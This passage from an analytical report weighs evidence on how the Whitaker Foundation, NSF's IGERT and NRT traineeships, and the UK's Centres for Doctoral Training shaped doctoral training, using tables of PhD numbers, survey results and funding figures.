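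To receive the money, universities had to match the foundation's contribution or come close to it, which committed them to the field after 2006. Boston University put up $18 million alongside a $14 million award that would pay for a dozen new faculty posts and some graduate fellowships, according to Boston University's *Summer calendar and community news edition* (2001). The University of Pennsylvania promised $42.8 million to match $14 million, according to Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education*. These figures probably exaggerate how much new money the awards brought in, because a university could count expansion it had already planned as its match.

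The largest grants, called Leadership Awards, also required a department within the engineering school and a full undergraduate curriculum, according to Miller and colleagues. Several of the programmes founded in the 1960s had started inside medical schools. Under the older arrangement, undergraduates specialised in a traditional branch of engineering, such as electrical or mechanical, and applied it to medicine. The new departments taught engineering and biology together from the start. In the 2004 slides *BME education after Whitaker*, Katona calls the first approach a "bridge" philosophy, which produces engineers who work on biomedical problems, and the second "integrative", which produces biomedical engineers. Katona dates the integrative approach to the late 1990s, when the large awards were starting. This shift is the clearest sign that the foundation influenced what the field taught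 as well as how many people it employed, although rapid progress in molecular biology was pushing curricula the same way.

An undergraduate curriculum also makes a department hard to close. Its students bring in tuition, the university needs professors to teach them, and some of the graduates go on to doctorates. The foundation never paid for most of these students, but it had helped to hire the people who taught them.

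After a fellowship programme closes, its alumni's share of the field shrinks, but a department can replace people who leave with others from the same field. Five years of stipends for a Whitaker fellow probably cost about $135,000, so $1 million would have supported about seven fellows. If the same sum brought in just one professor, who took on a new doctoral student every two years for 30 years, that professor would train 15 students, and the university would then hire a successor. But the professor would still need money to pay the students, and in this field much of it comes from NIH. The foundation could therefore make a department permanent only if another funder was ready to support its research.

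### What the fellowships added

The foundation began its graduate fellowships by choosing up to 30 students from 122 applicants, according to Veggeberg's *Bioengineering Grad Students To Begin Receiving Whitaker Foundation Support*. Each award offered $27,000 in stipends, plus education and travel expenses. Fellows could study at any institution that offered engineering degrees, preferably one with a concentration in biomedical engineering. Like other fellows, they did not depend on a supervisor's grant for their pay. The foundation expected to support up to 150 students at a time once the programme was fully running, which implies about five years of support each.

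If the $27,000 was an annual sum and 400 fellows each received it for five years, the stipends came to $54 million, or about 8% of what the foundation spent on the field. The fellows were also a minority of the field's doctoral students. American universities awarded between 189 and 252 PhDs a year in biomedical engineering from 1995 to 2002, according to the National Science Foundation's *Detailed Statistical Tables*. Thirty fellows a year would have been about one in eight of these graduates, or a smaller share if some earned their degrees in other branches of engineering.

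Some of these students would have entered the field anyway. In slides on how the foundation's closing would affect each kind of grant, Katona predicted that for fellowships, "excellent students will get other support". He expected the research grants to be missed and the number of departments to grow more slowly, and he suggested the slower growth might be a good thing. As president of a foundation about to close, he had reason to reassure people, but his prediction about fellowships is still informative because he was less reassuring about the research grants. It also fits the small effect of NSF's fellowships on PhD completion.

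The fellowships may have helped in ways that a count of PhDs misses. A well-paid national award could persuade a good engineering student that the field was respectable when many universities doubted it. Like NSF's awards, the fellowships may also have freed money for other students. But Don Giddens, dean of engineering at Georgia Tech, gave the main credit to other things, telling the Chronicle that grants to young researchers got people to take the field seriously, while "the real permanence" would come from new departments.

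The foundation also paid for training through universities. Sankaran's *Whitaker Foundation Awards Aim To Inspire Innovation* reports that in one round the foundation made 14 Special Opportunity Awards of $250,000 to $750,000 to teams that proposed new training programmes. Even the smallest award cost nearly as much as two fellowships, and a training programme could serve students for as long as the university kept it going.

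### The field after 2006

The United States had about 75 departments of biomedical engineering by 2006 and, according to *Regulation and Certification of (Bio)Medical Engineers*, 118 undergraduate programmes by 2018. The table shows how the number of doctorates changed, using figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*.

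| Year | Biomedical engineering PhDs | All engineering PhDs | Biomedical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 173 | 5,820 | 3.0% |
| 1999 | 245 | 5,330 | 4.6% |
| 2004 | 369 | 5,776 | 6.4% |
| 2009 | 834 | 7,642 | 10.9% |
| 2014 | 1,046 | 9,626 | 10.9% |
| 2019 | 1,163 | 10,298 | 11.3% |
| 2024 | 1,282 | 11,169 | 11.5% |

Biomedical engineering's share of engineering PhDs nearly quadrupled in 15 years and has stayed at about 11% since. Most of the growth in the number of PhDs came after the foundation stopped making new grants. We would expect this if the new departments were responsible, because a doctorate takes five or six years and most of the 2009 graduates would have enrolled soon after those departments opened. The share also did not fall when the foundation closed.

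The table probably overstates how much research changed. Before a university had a biomedical engineering department, a student who designed artificial joints might have earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering. Afterwards, the same work would count as biomedical engineering. The survey behind these figures also revised its list of fields in 2004, the year the count jumped from 280 to 369.

Many graduates stayed in universities and research institutes, which helped the field train its next generation. Among new PhDs in 2015–2019 whose employment was known, 52% of those in biomedical and related engineering took jobs there, compared with 33% across engineering and computer science. The biomedical share was down from 59% in 2010–2014, while the share going into industry rose from 25% to 33%. Some researchers had worried in 2006 that the foundation was training more people than the field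 could employ, and Katona admitted to the Chronicle that he occasionally worried about it too.

Biomedical engineering students are also still funded differently from other engineering students. *PhD Student Funding Patterns* analysed 103,373 responses to a federal survey of new engineering and computing PhDs from 2007 to 2016. A higher percentage of students relied mainly on fellowships in biomedical and biological engineering than in any other branch of engineering, and a lower percentage held research or teaching assistantships than in nearly all other branches. When the researchers grouped subjects by how students were funded, biomedical engineering was the only branch of engineering in the same group as most of the biological sciences.

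The similarity to biology suggests that this pattern comes from the life sciences' funding customs, which biomedical engineers share because they apply to the same agencies. Whitaker's 400 fellows were too few, and most of them came too early, to explain a pattern among thousands of students who graduated after the foundation closed. The foundation may have contributed indirectly by making the field large enough to win money from those agencies.

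Other funders partly replaced the Whitaker Foundation. The Wallace H. Coulter Foundation gave Case Western Reserve University $4.8 million between 2006 and 2011 for projects to turn laboratory work into products. Whitaker itself left $20 million to send young American biomedical engineers abroad, but that scheme appears to have ended, since IIE's *Whitaker International Fellows and Scholars Program* describes it in the past tense. The departments now depend heavily on government money. In 2025, a survey cited by the Biomedical Engineering Society found that 71% of responding departments had lost grants since January and 45% expected to admit fewer graduate students. These figures may be too high, because the society was campaigning for research funding when it published them and departments that had lost money may have been more likely to respond. Still, a permanent department can't guarantee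 a steady supply of PhD students.

### Did the foundation create the field?

The field's early history makes it hard to accept Philanthropy Roundtable's claim that the foundation "essentially invented biomedical engineering as a freestanding and highly productive discipline". The University of Pennsylvania awarded the country's first PhD in the subject around 1960, Boston University set up its department in 1966, and the Biomedical Engineering Society was founded in 1968. Katona counts about 40 American universities offering degrees in the field by 1975, the year Whitaker died.

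NIH had paid for much of this early growth. J. H. U. Brown, who ran an NIH training committee from 1960, recalls in the society's history that the agency started both training programmes and research groups in the subject. The centre for biomedical engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute opened in 1974, doubled its enrolment over the next decade and became a department, according to *The development of biomedical engineering as experienced by one biomedical engineer*, whose author had NIH support for his laboratory. The centre did this without any of the large awards the foundation later made.

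But growth had slowed before 1991. The number of degree programmes rose only from about 40 to about 50 between 1975 and 1990, then passed 100 by 2003. There were only 22 departments in the early 1990s. The strongest case for the foundation's influence is that it helped turn an existing but scattered subject into one with its own departments, but between 15 and 23 of the roughly 53 departments added by 2006 were not among those it helped to establish. Katona told the Chronicle that the foundation's grants encouraged other universities to follow. Those universities may also have been responding to the same students and research opportunities that attracted the foundation.

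The foundation's effect is hard to separate from NIH's. As *Biomechanics and neural control of movement, 20 years later* points out, the agency's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, just as universities were opening biomedical engineering departments. In December 2000 President Clinton signed the law that created NIH's institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering. By 2006 the institute was awarding $270 million in grants a year, about four times what the foundation had spent at its peak. Miller and colleagues think the foundation's influence likely led to the institute. Jen-shih Lee, a former president of the Biomedical Engineering Society, instead credits an umbrella body that lobbied for the whole field. Both could be right, since a field with more departments has more people to lobby for it, but neither account offers evidence from the legislators who voted for the institute.

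The Whitaker Foundation did not fund universities overseas, so growth abroad is a useful check on its influence. An international federation of biomedical engineering societies had existed since 1959, and *Regulation and Certification of (Bio)Medical Engineers* describes Romania's efforts to regulate the profession. So the field spread abroad without Whitaker's money. But this doesn't show how fast it would have grown in the United States without the foundation, and foreign universities may have copied American departments that the foundation had paid for.

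Shu Chien of the University of California, San Diego, estimated that the field would have needed 20 more years to get as far without the foundation. Chien is a distinguished bioengineer, but he also led one of the first two departments to receive a Leadership Award. Most accounts are similarly weakened by ties to the foundation. It paid for the Biomedical Engineering Society's history, and Miller and several of his colleagues work at universities that it funded. Katona, who had the most reason to praise the foundation, makes a more modest claim. In the society's history, he attributes the field's growth mainly to advances in biology and then to students' interest, and says that the foundation "accelerated the process". His slides list the foundation last of four causes.

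### What a fair comparison would need

Philanthropy Roundtable reports that the foundation launched the careers of 1,500 biomedical engineers, who started more than 100 companies and earned 278 patents. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those companies and patents the grants produced. *The Impact of Postgraduate Health Technology Innovation Training* used a better design on a small scale, comparing 114 alumni of Stanford's Biodesign fellowship, which trains engineers and doctors to develop medical devices, with finalists the programme had interviewed and rejected. Among the alumni, 60% worked in health technology, compared with 35% of the rejected finalists. Some of that gap is probably a selection effect.

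A similar study of Whitaker's fellows would need the names of the applicants it rejected, such as the 92 or more in the first round. The research grants would be harder to study this way. Katona told the Chronicle that in the boom years the foundation could fund "virtually every highly rated proposal", so few of the people it turned down had proposals nearly as strong as those it funded.

The awards to universities allow a better test of whether the money caused the growth, because the foundation made them in different years. Johns Hopkins won its large award in 1998 and Rochester its first in 2001. If the money caused the growth, each university's output of PhDs should have started to climb about five years after its award, whereas the doubling of NIH's budget would have affected all of them at once. An evaluator would also have to sort dissertations from every engineering department by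 subject, including mechanical and chemical engineering, to find out how much biomedical research was new and how much had only moved to a department with a different name.

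## The US programme to train interdisciplinary scientists

While the Whitaker Foundation set out to build one field, NSF tried to change how researchers work across science and engineering through its Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT) programme. IGERT paid doctoral students while they learned to combine the knowledge and methods of several disciplines, and one of its stated aims was "a cultural change in graduate education". It held its first competition in 1998 and its last in 2013. It made 278 awards, which supported about 6,500 graduate students, according to IGERT's website. At $2.5 million to $3 million each, the awards would have cost roughly $700 million to $800 million in all.

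IGERT students spent only part of their doctorates in the programme and then had to satisfy ordinary departments and employers. Their experience therefore helps show whether people keep a way of working they learned early when later stages of their careers reward something else.

### What the grants paid for

In the early 1990s many new American PhDs could not find the research posts they had trained for, and other employers complained that they were too specialised. In 1995 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended moving student support towards training grants and teaching students a wider range of skills. IGERT's design followed this and similar proposals, according to *Evaluation of the Initial Impacts* (Carney, Chawla and colleagues, 2006).

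NSF gave the money to teams of professors, who proposed an interdisciplinary theme, chose the students and designed the training. It required features such as teamwork, instruction in research ethics and opportunities for internships, but let the professors largely choose the theme. NSF was therefore trying to change how students did research more than which subjects they studied. Only about one preliminary proposal in ten led to an award, according to *The Snowbird Charrette* (Hackett and Rhoten, 2009).

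Most of the money went to students, who by the mid-2000s received $30,000 a year plus tuition. They took part for two years on average, according to *IGERT Evaluation OMB Submission* (2011). They also had to meet their home department's requirements for the doctorate.

### What students and professors reported

NSF hired Abt Associates, a research firm, to evaluate the programme. In 2004 and 2005, Carney and her colleagues at the firm surveyed students and professors from 52 of the first 57 projects. To form a comparison group, they asked the heads of IGERT departments which departments they competed with for doctoral students, and left out any that had IGERT projects. Of the students contacted, 85% of the IGERT group and 76% of the comparison group replied.

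| What students reported | IGERT | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Did multidisciplinary research | 76% | 42% |
| Worked on team research projects | 66% | 50% |
| Did research with students from other disciplines | 64% | 36% |
| Had training in communicating outside their discipline | 50% | 22% |
| Felt very well prepared to work in multidisciplinary teams | 42% | 19% |
| Felt very well prepared to communicate outside their field | 34% | 13% |

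All these figures are self-reported. The first four rows are fairly reliable, because students can usually remember whether they worked on a team project or took a course. They show that IGERT students received a different kind of training. The last two rows measure confidence, which may not match ability. Students and professors in both groups also reported similar depth of training in the student's own subject, so it did not seem to them that the extra breadth had reduced depth.

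Professors' opinions of their students show why such reports need care. Three-quarters of IGERT professors thought their IGERT students were better qualified than the usual students in their department. However, IGERT students scored lower on average on the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, than American students in the comparison departments, with verbal averages of 576 and 619. These findings could both be true, because the professors were comparing students within their own departments. Carney and colleagues also acknowledge that department heads may have named slightly stronger rivals for the comparison. But the professors may have been biased, since they had chosen the students and won the grant themselves.

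IGERT professors were more likely than comparison professors to teach with colleagues from other departments, mentor students from other disciplines and publish outside their own. Large majorities said the programme had helped them start working with colleagues elsewhere in the university. But professors who apply for an interdisciplinary grant probably already work across disciplines, and a survey taken after the award can't show how much they changed.

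Evidence of change in the universities comes mainly from the people who ran the projects. They reported new courses, degrees and certificates, and many said other departments had copied parts of their programmes. Abt Associates conceded that these effects "may appear to be small within the scope of universities". Professors also saw less institutional support for interdisciplinary education than for interdisciplinary research.

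### Dissertations and first jobs

In 2008 Abt Associates surveyed doctoral graduates, matching those from IGERT with graduates of similar departments by citizenship and year of graduation. Carney and Neishi (2010), in *Bridging Disciplinary Divides*, report that 75% of the IGERT graduates had drawn on at least two disciplines in their dissertations, compared with 61% of the others. The gap was wider for three or more disciplines, at 56% and 35%.

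This is the best evidence that IGERT changed the research its students did. It depends on what each graduate counted as a separate discipline, but that would matter less if both groups counted the same way. Selection is a bigger problem. Among IGERT graduates, 85% said they had been keen on interdisciplinary education when they applied to graduate school, compared with 75% of the others. Even if all the keen applicants had written interdisciplinary dissertations and nobody else had, this difference would explain only 10 points of the 14-point gap in interdisciplinary dissertations (75% against 61%), and it probably explains less. But the question did not measure how strong the interest was, and students who sought out an IGERT project may have been the keenest.

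IGERT graduates also finished sooner, in 5.63 years on average compared with 6.04. They attributed this partly to funding that let them concentrate on their own research. Part of the gap may also exist because IGERT only began in 1998. A student who joined at the start of a doctorate and graduated by 2006, the last year in the comparison, could not have taken much more than eight years, while the other group could include people who had taken longer.

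Both groups found similar kinds of jobs, mostly in universities, then in industry and government. IGERT graduates were one to eight years past the doctorate when surveyed. They were no more likely than the other group to collaborate with people outside their discipline (83% and 81%), but they were more likely to work on projects that required combining disciplines (84% and 73%) and to teach courses that combined them (63% and 50%).

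By then, scientists normally worked with people from other disciplines, however they had trained. If IGERT had a lasting effect, it was on how closely its graduates combined the disciplines. Low response rates, 66% for the IGERT graduates and 52% for the others, weaken the comparison, and Carney and Neishi call their findings exploratory because of possible selection bias. A survey of activities also cannot show whether IGERT graduates were better at interdisciplinary research.

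### The Snowbird experiment

Hackett and Rhoten, two social scientists who studied IGERT for four years, tried to measure students' ability directly. In August 2006 they brought 48 graduate students to Snowbird, Utah, and gave them two and a half days to design a study of an environmental problem. They took the format from the charrette, an exercise in which architecture students solve a design problem by a deadline.

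They had sent posters to nearly 600 graduate programmes and chosen the 48 students from 158 applicants. They divided the students into eight groups of six, four made up of IGERT students and four of students from ordinary programmes. In each set of four, two groups had students in their first or second year and two had students further on. Every group included students from the life, physical and social sciences.

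Each group wrote a five-page proposal and gave a 20-minute presentation. Experts, including ecologists, an economist and a mathematician, then independently rated 15 aspects of each proposal from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Hackett and Rhoten expected the IGERT groups to do better at both stages, and by a wider margin among the older students.

| Average rating | Years 1–2, IGERT | Years 1–2, other | Year 3 on, IGERT | Year 3 on, other |
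|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual merit | 3.58 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 3.08 |
| Broader impacts | 3.33 | 3.08 | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| Disciplinary quality | 3.36 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.21 |
| Interdisciplinary quality | 3.16 | 3.07 | 2.70 | 3.32 |
| Scientific reasoning | 3.33 | 2.94 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| Average of all 15 ratings | 3.30 | 3.01 | 2.76 | 3.16 |

The younger IGERT groups scored about 0.3 higher than their peers, but the older ones scored 0.4 lower. The older IGERT groups did especially badly on integration, which the programme had trained them to do. They averaged 2.33 on this measure of whether a proposal tackled a whole problem within one framework, compared with 3.33 for the other older groups.

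Observers took notes in each room. Both younger IGERT groups began by looking for a broad question that would matter to natural and social scientists. One chose the resilience of estuaries, a topic that needed its ecologists and its economists. One of the older IGERT groups planned its full two and a half days before reading the problem. Both older groups insisted that the project use every member's expertise. Students in one were reluctant to go far beyond what they knew because it would take more time and effort, and students in the other would not compromise on their own disciplines' methods.

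### Did later incentives undo the training?

Hackett and Rhoten think the demands of an academic career pulled the older students back to their disciplines. IGERT projects often began with intense interdisciplinary courses and activities, but these decreased as students reached their qualifying exams and dissertations. Professors in the student's discipline judge the exams and dissertations, and most academic jobs are in disciplinary departments. By their third year, students had more to lose from an unconventional idea. Hackett and Rhoten argue that in the experiment, these students looked for a formula for collaborating instead of working on the problem.

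This explanation is plausible, and it would account for why the young doctors who trained at NIH fared differently. They partly kept their leaning towards laboratory science, and many joined expanding medical schools that wanted researchers, whereas IGERT students had to return to departments that rewarded something other than what the programme had taught.

But incentives alone do not explain the scores. Students in ordinary programmes face the same exams and job market, yet their older groups scored slightly higher than their younger ones. If the pull of the disciplines had merely cancelled out the IGERT training, the older IGERT groups should have scored as well as the other older groups, but they scored lower. Something about IGERT itself therefore seems to have held them back. Dividing their time between two sets of demands may have left the students weaker in their own disciplines,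 which would fit their lower scores for disciplinary quality. The lessons in collaboration may also have hindered them, as the observers' notes suggest.

The younger groups' results also fit this explanation poorly. Their lead was smallest on interdisciplinary quality, at 0.09 points, and much larger on intellectual merit and scientific reasoning. They look more like generally stronger students than students who had learned to combine disciplines. Average GRE scores were almost the same in all four categories, but the test doesn't measure originality or research experience.

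The whole pattern could also be chance. Hackett and Rhoten compared the scores that each judge gave to each pair of groups, ignoring ties. Among the younger students, IGERT groups won 116 of 163 comparisons, and among the older students the other groups won 115 of 154. They calculated that each result would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. But that calculation treats every rating as separate evidence, when one good idea could raise a group's scores from all the judges on all 15 items.

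Counting groups is safer. If IGERT made no difference, its two groups would still take the top two places among the four younger groups one time in 6. They would take both the top two places among the younger groups and the bottom two among the older ones one time in 36. But a clean split in either direction at both stages would have looked like a finding, and one of the four possible combinations would occur by chance one time in 9.

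The students were also volunteers. A third-year student in an ordinary department who answers a poster about interdisciplinary research is probably unusually keen on it, so the older comparison groups may have been stronger than typical students. Finally, the older and younger students came from different intakes. The older ones had mostly started before NSF raised the IGERT stipend from $27,500 to $30,000 for new awards, and had joined projects that were newer and less practised. Later intakes may have been better chosen or better taught. Repeating the exercise with the same students in their first and fourth years would show whether individuals declined.

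Abt's survey of graduates is some evidence that the training had a lasting effect, since IGERT graduates reported doing more interdisciplinary work years after leaving. Both results could be right, because people can keep doing interdisciplinary research without being better at it than their colleagues.

Hackett and Rhoten suggest two remedies, depending on the cause. If incentives are the problem, students need support throughout the doctorate and into their first jobs. If students lack a firm grounding, they should learn one discipline first and then practise combining it with others.

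### What NSF changed in the successor programme

NSF replaced IGERT in 2014 with the NSF Research Traineeship (NRT). By its tenth year, NRT had made 194 project awards and trained more than 5,000 students, according to NSF's *Celebrating 10 years of NRT*. The new programme kept the interdisciplinary training and still gives most projects up to $3 million over five years. It also admits research-based master's students and prepares students for a wider range of careers. Separate, smaller grants have paid universities to test new approaches to graduate education.

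*Lessons learned from interdisciplinary US national science foundation research traineeship-supported graduate programs* (Kumar, Worosz and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the changes as responses to weaknesses in IGERT. IGERT projects did not have to open their activities to graduate students the grant did not fund, and the activities often stopped when the grant ended. NSF now expects projects to reach these students and to continue the successful parts after the grant ends.

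NSF also took more control over which subjects the traineeships covered. In its budget request for 2014, it said the new traineeships would be in areas that match national priorities and where science is changing rapidly. In a later round it gave $45 million to 15 projects in areas such as AI, quantum science and biotechnology, according to NSF's *Innovative traineeships prepare the next generation of STEM leaders*. IGERT had asked professors to propose any good interdisciplinary theme, whereas NRT can also steer students towards particular topics.

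There is some evidence that projects now reach more people. Kumar and colleagues drew on their experience of running three NRT projects and asked the coordinators of 100 projects for records of their training activities. Twenty replied, and their projects had run 623 activities in a year, 65% of them open to people outside the funded group. Communication, teamwork and other interdisciplinary skills took up 52% of the time, and technical training in a discipline took up 7%. The coordinators who replied may have been those with the most activities to report, and the records don't show what students learned.

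The three projects that Kumar and colleagues describe in detail all continued in part after their grants ended. Michigan State University turned its courses in computational plant science into a graduate certificate. Boston University kept its workshops, internships and project manager post. Auburn University kept a science communication course and an annual symposium. Courses cost little to continue once a professor has designed them. None of the three universities lists stipends among what it kept, so what remains is optional training and support for students paid from other sources.

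The pressures Hackett and Rhoten described remain. Kumar and colleagues report that tenure decisions still reward individual work within a discipline, and that administrators may object when a professor spends time on a project that doesn't directly benefit the home department. A grant to one university can do little about this, because its graduates will look for jobs at other universities.

Indiana University tried to solve part of the problem by making the interdisciplinary work count towards a degree. Its NRT students took a double doctorate, in complex networks and in a second subject such as cognitive science or sociology. Ginda, Börner and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing the next generation of Complex Networks and Systems scientists*, report that the university admitted 35 students, most of them between 2017 and 2021. By 2024 seven had earned both doctorates and nine had left, four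 of them with master's degrees. Many were still working towards their degrees, so it is too early to judge the completion rate, but meeting two sets of requirements is clearly demanding.

Students in the Indiana programme mostly agreed each year that it had improved their interdisciplinary skills. They were less positive about its effect on their writing and grant applications, and one complained of too little training in complex systems methods. The evaluation had no comparison group, and the share of doctoral students who gave usable answers fell from 83% in 2019 to 24% in 2023. The students who stopped answering may have been the least satisfied. Other recent evaluations also rely on students' own reports. *Benefits of a non-traditional science communication and internship experience* (Dasgupta, Schillerberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses comments from students at Auburn who had completed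 two of the project's courses. In *From Ridge 2 Reef*, students at the University of California, Irvine, reported gains in communication, leadership and data analysis.

Kumar and colleagues know of no study of NRT as a whole, and most projects do not publish their evaluations. NSF may be preparing for a better evaluation. Since 2021 it has collected data on students and projects that researchers could use to choose comparison groups, according to NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). According to ECR Hub's *Examining Training Environments and Career Outcomes of Interdisciplinary STEM PhD Students*, Ohio State University is leading an NSF-funded study of the careers of interdisciplinary PhD students, which is due to end in 2026.

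IGERT is still worth evaluating again. NSF turned down about two-thirds of the teams it invited to submit full proposals, so evaluators could compare departments that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. The first students are now more than 20 years into their careers, long enough for evaluators to tell from their publications whether they kept combining disciplines.

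## The UK's Centres for Doctoral Training

NSF let professors choose the themes of IGERT projects and began to name subjects only in the programme that replaced it. Since 2009, when the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) opened its first Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs), British research councils have trained students in groups on subjects the councils choose. Universities compete for the centres every four or five years, and a centre that loses stops taking students, so EPSRC has added and dropped research subjects several times by changing which cohorts it funds. Evaluators, however, have mostly collected evidence on students' experiences, skills and jobs.

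### How a centre works

A centre takes about 15 new students a year in one research area, such as fusion power. According to Physics World's *‘Dismay’ as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme*, students start with taught courses and may do two short research projects, sometimes in a company, before choosing one to continue as a thesis. Few research assistants can try out two topics before committing to one.

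An award usually lasts nine years because it covers five yearly groups of students on four-year doctorates, according to the Geospatial AI CDT's *What is a Centre for Doctoral Training?* (2022). The research council normally pays for only some of the students, and the university or its partners pay for the rest.

Because the award pays for training and not for research, a university has to show that the country needs people trained in the subject. It does this mainly with letters in which companies promise cash, internships or the use of equipment. Companies therefore influence the choice of subject before a centre admits any students. Some later co-supervise students or sponsor particular projects.

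### Four rounds of funding

| Round | Centres | Universities | Students | EPSRC's money | Total with partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 59 | | | | |
| 2013 | 115 | 40 | Over 7,000 | £500 million | £950 million |
| 2019 | 75 | 31 | About 4,600 | £446 million | £830 million |
| 2024 | 65 | 33 (as leaders) | Over 4,000 | £479 million | £1.09 billion |

The totals are not strictly comparable, because partners' contributions include goods and services as well as cash. Chemistry World's *Doctoral training receives £1 billion but student numbers to fall by 5%* gives £944 million for the 2019 round, probably because it includes more of these contributions.

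EPSRC's own spending, which is easier to compare, rose from about £71,000 per student in 2013 to £97,000 in 2019. It was about £110,000 in 2024 if student numbers fell by the 5% that UKRI's *EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training exercise 2023* reports. EPSRC blames higher fees and stipends. It had planned to spend £324 million on about 40 centres in the 2024 round, according to Times Higher Education's *Engineering and physics PhD numbers to fall despite extra funding* (2024), but then found another £135 million.

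The sharpest cut came in 2019, when EPSRC renewed only 35 of its 115 centres. A review panel had scored every centre from 1 to 4 in 2017. EPSRC's chief executive announced that the centres were setting a "gold standard", but the council released the scores only after an academic requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Times Higher Education's *UK research council ‘misleading’ on quality of doctoral training* (2018), 44 centres received the top score, "good", and the panel had called in 19 for interviews because they fell short of "satisfactory".

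EPSRC renewed 16 of the 44 top-rated centres (36%) and 19 of the other 71 (27%), so a top score helped a centre only a little. Loughborough University's centre in embedded intelligence was among the 28 top-rated centres that were not renewed, though its director said its new proposal had also had strong peer reviews. University College London's quantum technology centre and Cambridge's sensor centre were renewed with the bottom score.

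Some directors suspected that EPSRC was favouring strategic subjects over good training. EPSRC denied this and said it had judged new and existing centres by the same criteria to give new areas a fair chance. A member of one interview panel told Times Higher Education that she had not known about the scores. This supports EPSRC's denial, since a panel that never saw the scores would often have rejected good centres unintentionally. But it also means the council learned how well its centres trained people and then largely ignored this when choosing the next ones.

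### Who chooses the topics

EPSRC and the government choose the broad areas. The first centres concentrated on the digital economy, nanoscience and energy. By 2024 the government had named five "critical technologies", and UKRI's *£1 billion doctoral training investment announced* lists centres under each: five for quantum technologies, five for AI, four for semiconductors, three for telecoms and two for engineering biology. One centre appears under both semiconductors and telecoms, so 18 of the 65 centres, or 28%, were in critical technologies. The Ministry of Defence also paid £16 million towards two centres on defence and security.

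Universities then propose subjects within or outside these areas. In the 2024 round they submitted outline bids, and panels invited the best bidders to make full proposals (EPSRC (2023)). Many of the winning proposals were on subjects that ministers had not listed, such as harmful noise, water systems, and algebra and geometry. Universities have considerable freedom at this stage, but they know what the funder wants and write their bids to match.

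Supervisors choose most of the individual projects, and students often pick from their list, as at the nuclear centre SATURN. Someone whose question interests no supervisor in the centre will have to go elsewhere. So although EPSRC can move money between subjects, the questions within each subject still come largely from professors who were already there.

### Subjects that gained and lost centres

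The centres have covered energy since 2009, but the emphasis has changed. Nine of the 2024 centres come under "energy and decarbonisation", including centres for hydrogen, offshore wind and negative emissions. The phrase "net zero" appears in the titles of eight of the 65 centres, including those for aviation, process industries and formulation engineering, which is the design of mixtures such as paints and medicines. Britain adopted its net-zero emissions target in 2019, after that year's funding round. Some of these centres probably direct students to new problems, while others may have relabelled work their professors would have done anyway, and only the students' theses could show which.

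EPSRC's list no longer has headings for the digital economy and nanoscience, but related work continues. A centre at Manchester studies materials one or a few atoms thick, and others cover cybersecurity and data visualisation. Quantum technology now has its own heading, with five centres and an extra £16 million.

A subject that loses its centre does not disappear at once. Enrolled students can finish, and supervisors can still recruit through EPSRC's Doctoral Training Partnerships, block grants that universities spread across many subjects. Universities can also regain centres. Leicester, Loughborough and Southampton had no EPSRC centres after the 2019 round, but each leads one or two in the 2024 round, though Loughborough's is for hydrogen rather than embedded intelligence. Warwick's centre in mathematics for real-world systems, one of the top-rated centres that survived in 2019, is not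 on the 2024 list.

EPSRC (2021) reported no significant change between 2014/15 and 2018/19 in the proportion of its students in each broad theme. This is only weak evidence that the centres had little effect on the mix of subjects. The 115 centres of 2013 were all recruiting in those years, so the figures miss the cuts and additions of 2019. A theme as broad as engineering can also keep the same share of students while the topics within it change.

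### What the reviews measured

EPSRC first evaluated the centres in 2011, and the review helped persuade it to nearly double their number. The panel found that most were making good progress or better, that they were an effective way to train a group of students, and that they brought in substantial money from industry (Howgego and Jump (2012), in *Research intelligence*). The review did not compare the students with similar ones outside the centres. Alison Rodger, who directed a centre at Warwick, had tried to make that comparison but gave up because it was "just about impossible to work out what the control group is". She thought the centres' students might do well simply because the centres attracted the best applicants. EPSRC had no plans to record what the students published or where they went to work.

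The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, had already done a better study. In the 1990s it paid for four-year neuroscience doctorates at University College London that resembled the later centres. It compared students who took up places with people who had been offered places but chose an ordinary three-year doctorate. Nine years after starting, the four-year students had published twice as many papers. Because the programme had selected both groups, the comparison removes much of the selection effect, but those who chose the longer training may have been more committed to research. The trust did not sort the papers by topic.

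The 2021 review covered all of EPSRC's doctoral students, who number about 11,000 at a time and cost some £200 million a year. More than 80% of engineering and physical science graduates had jobs six months after finishing. EPSRC graduates were more likely than engineering and physical science graduates overall to work in industry (40%) or in careers related to science and technology (77%). These figures combine centre students with those on block grants and industrial awards, so they can't be used to measure what the centres add.

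For the same review, the research institute RAND Europe looked for outside evidence. For *EPSRC review of doctoral education*, Stevenson, d'Angelo and colleagues (2021) searched three databases and kept 114 of the 4,455 studies they found. Most came from outside the UK, especially the United States. They concluded that doctorates give people technical and transferable skills that employers value. They also reported a lack of studies that compared groups or followed graduates over time, and found none that measured whether one way of organising a doctorate led to better results than another. RAND Europe and Vitae, which supports researchers' careers, also ran focus groups with EPSRC's students. RAND Europe's *Exploring the value of engineering and physical sciences doctorates* reports that these students were generally positive about their supervision and training.

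The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science, commissioned the consultancy Pye Tait to review its training groups. NERC's *Cohort training review* describes an open online survey and discussions with directors, administrators and student representatives. This is a reasonable way to find out what annoys people and what they would keep. But people who choose to answer the survey may not be typical, and directors have an interest in the model continuing.

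Students' accounts are not all favourable. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) copied EPSRC's model for the social sciences, admitting its first students in 2011. For *The DTC Effect* (2018), Budd, O'Connell and colleagues interviewed 30 senior staff and 30 doctoral students at universities inside and outside the scheme, and analysed national figures on enrolments and degrees. Staff liked the idea of training students in groups, but students funded through the centres knew little about them, and where a doctoral community existed, students had almost always created it themselves. Thirty students can't represent a whole system, but their accounts are informative because they had no reason to defend the centres.

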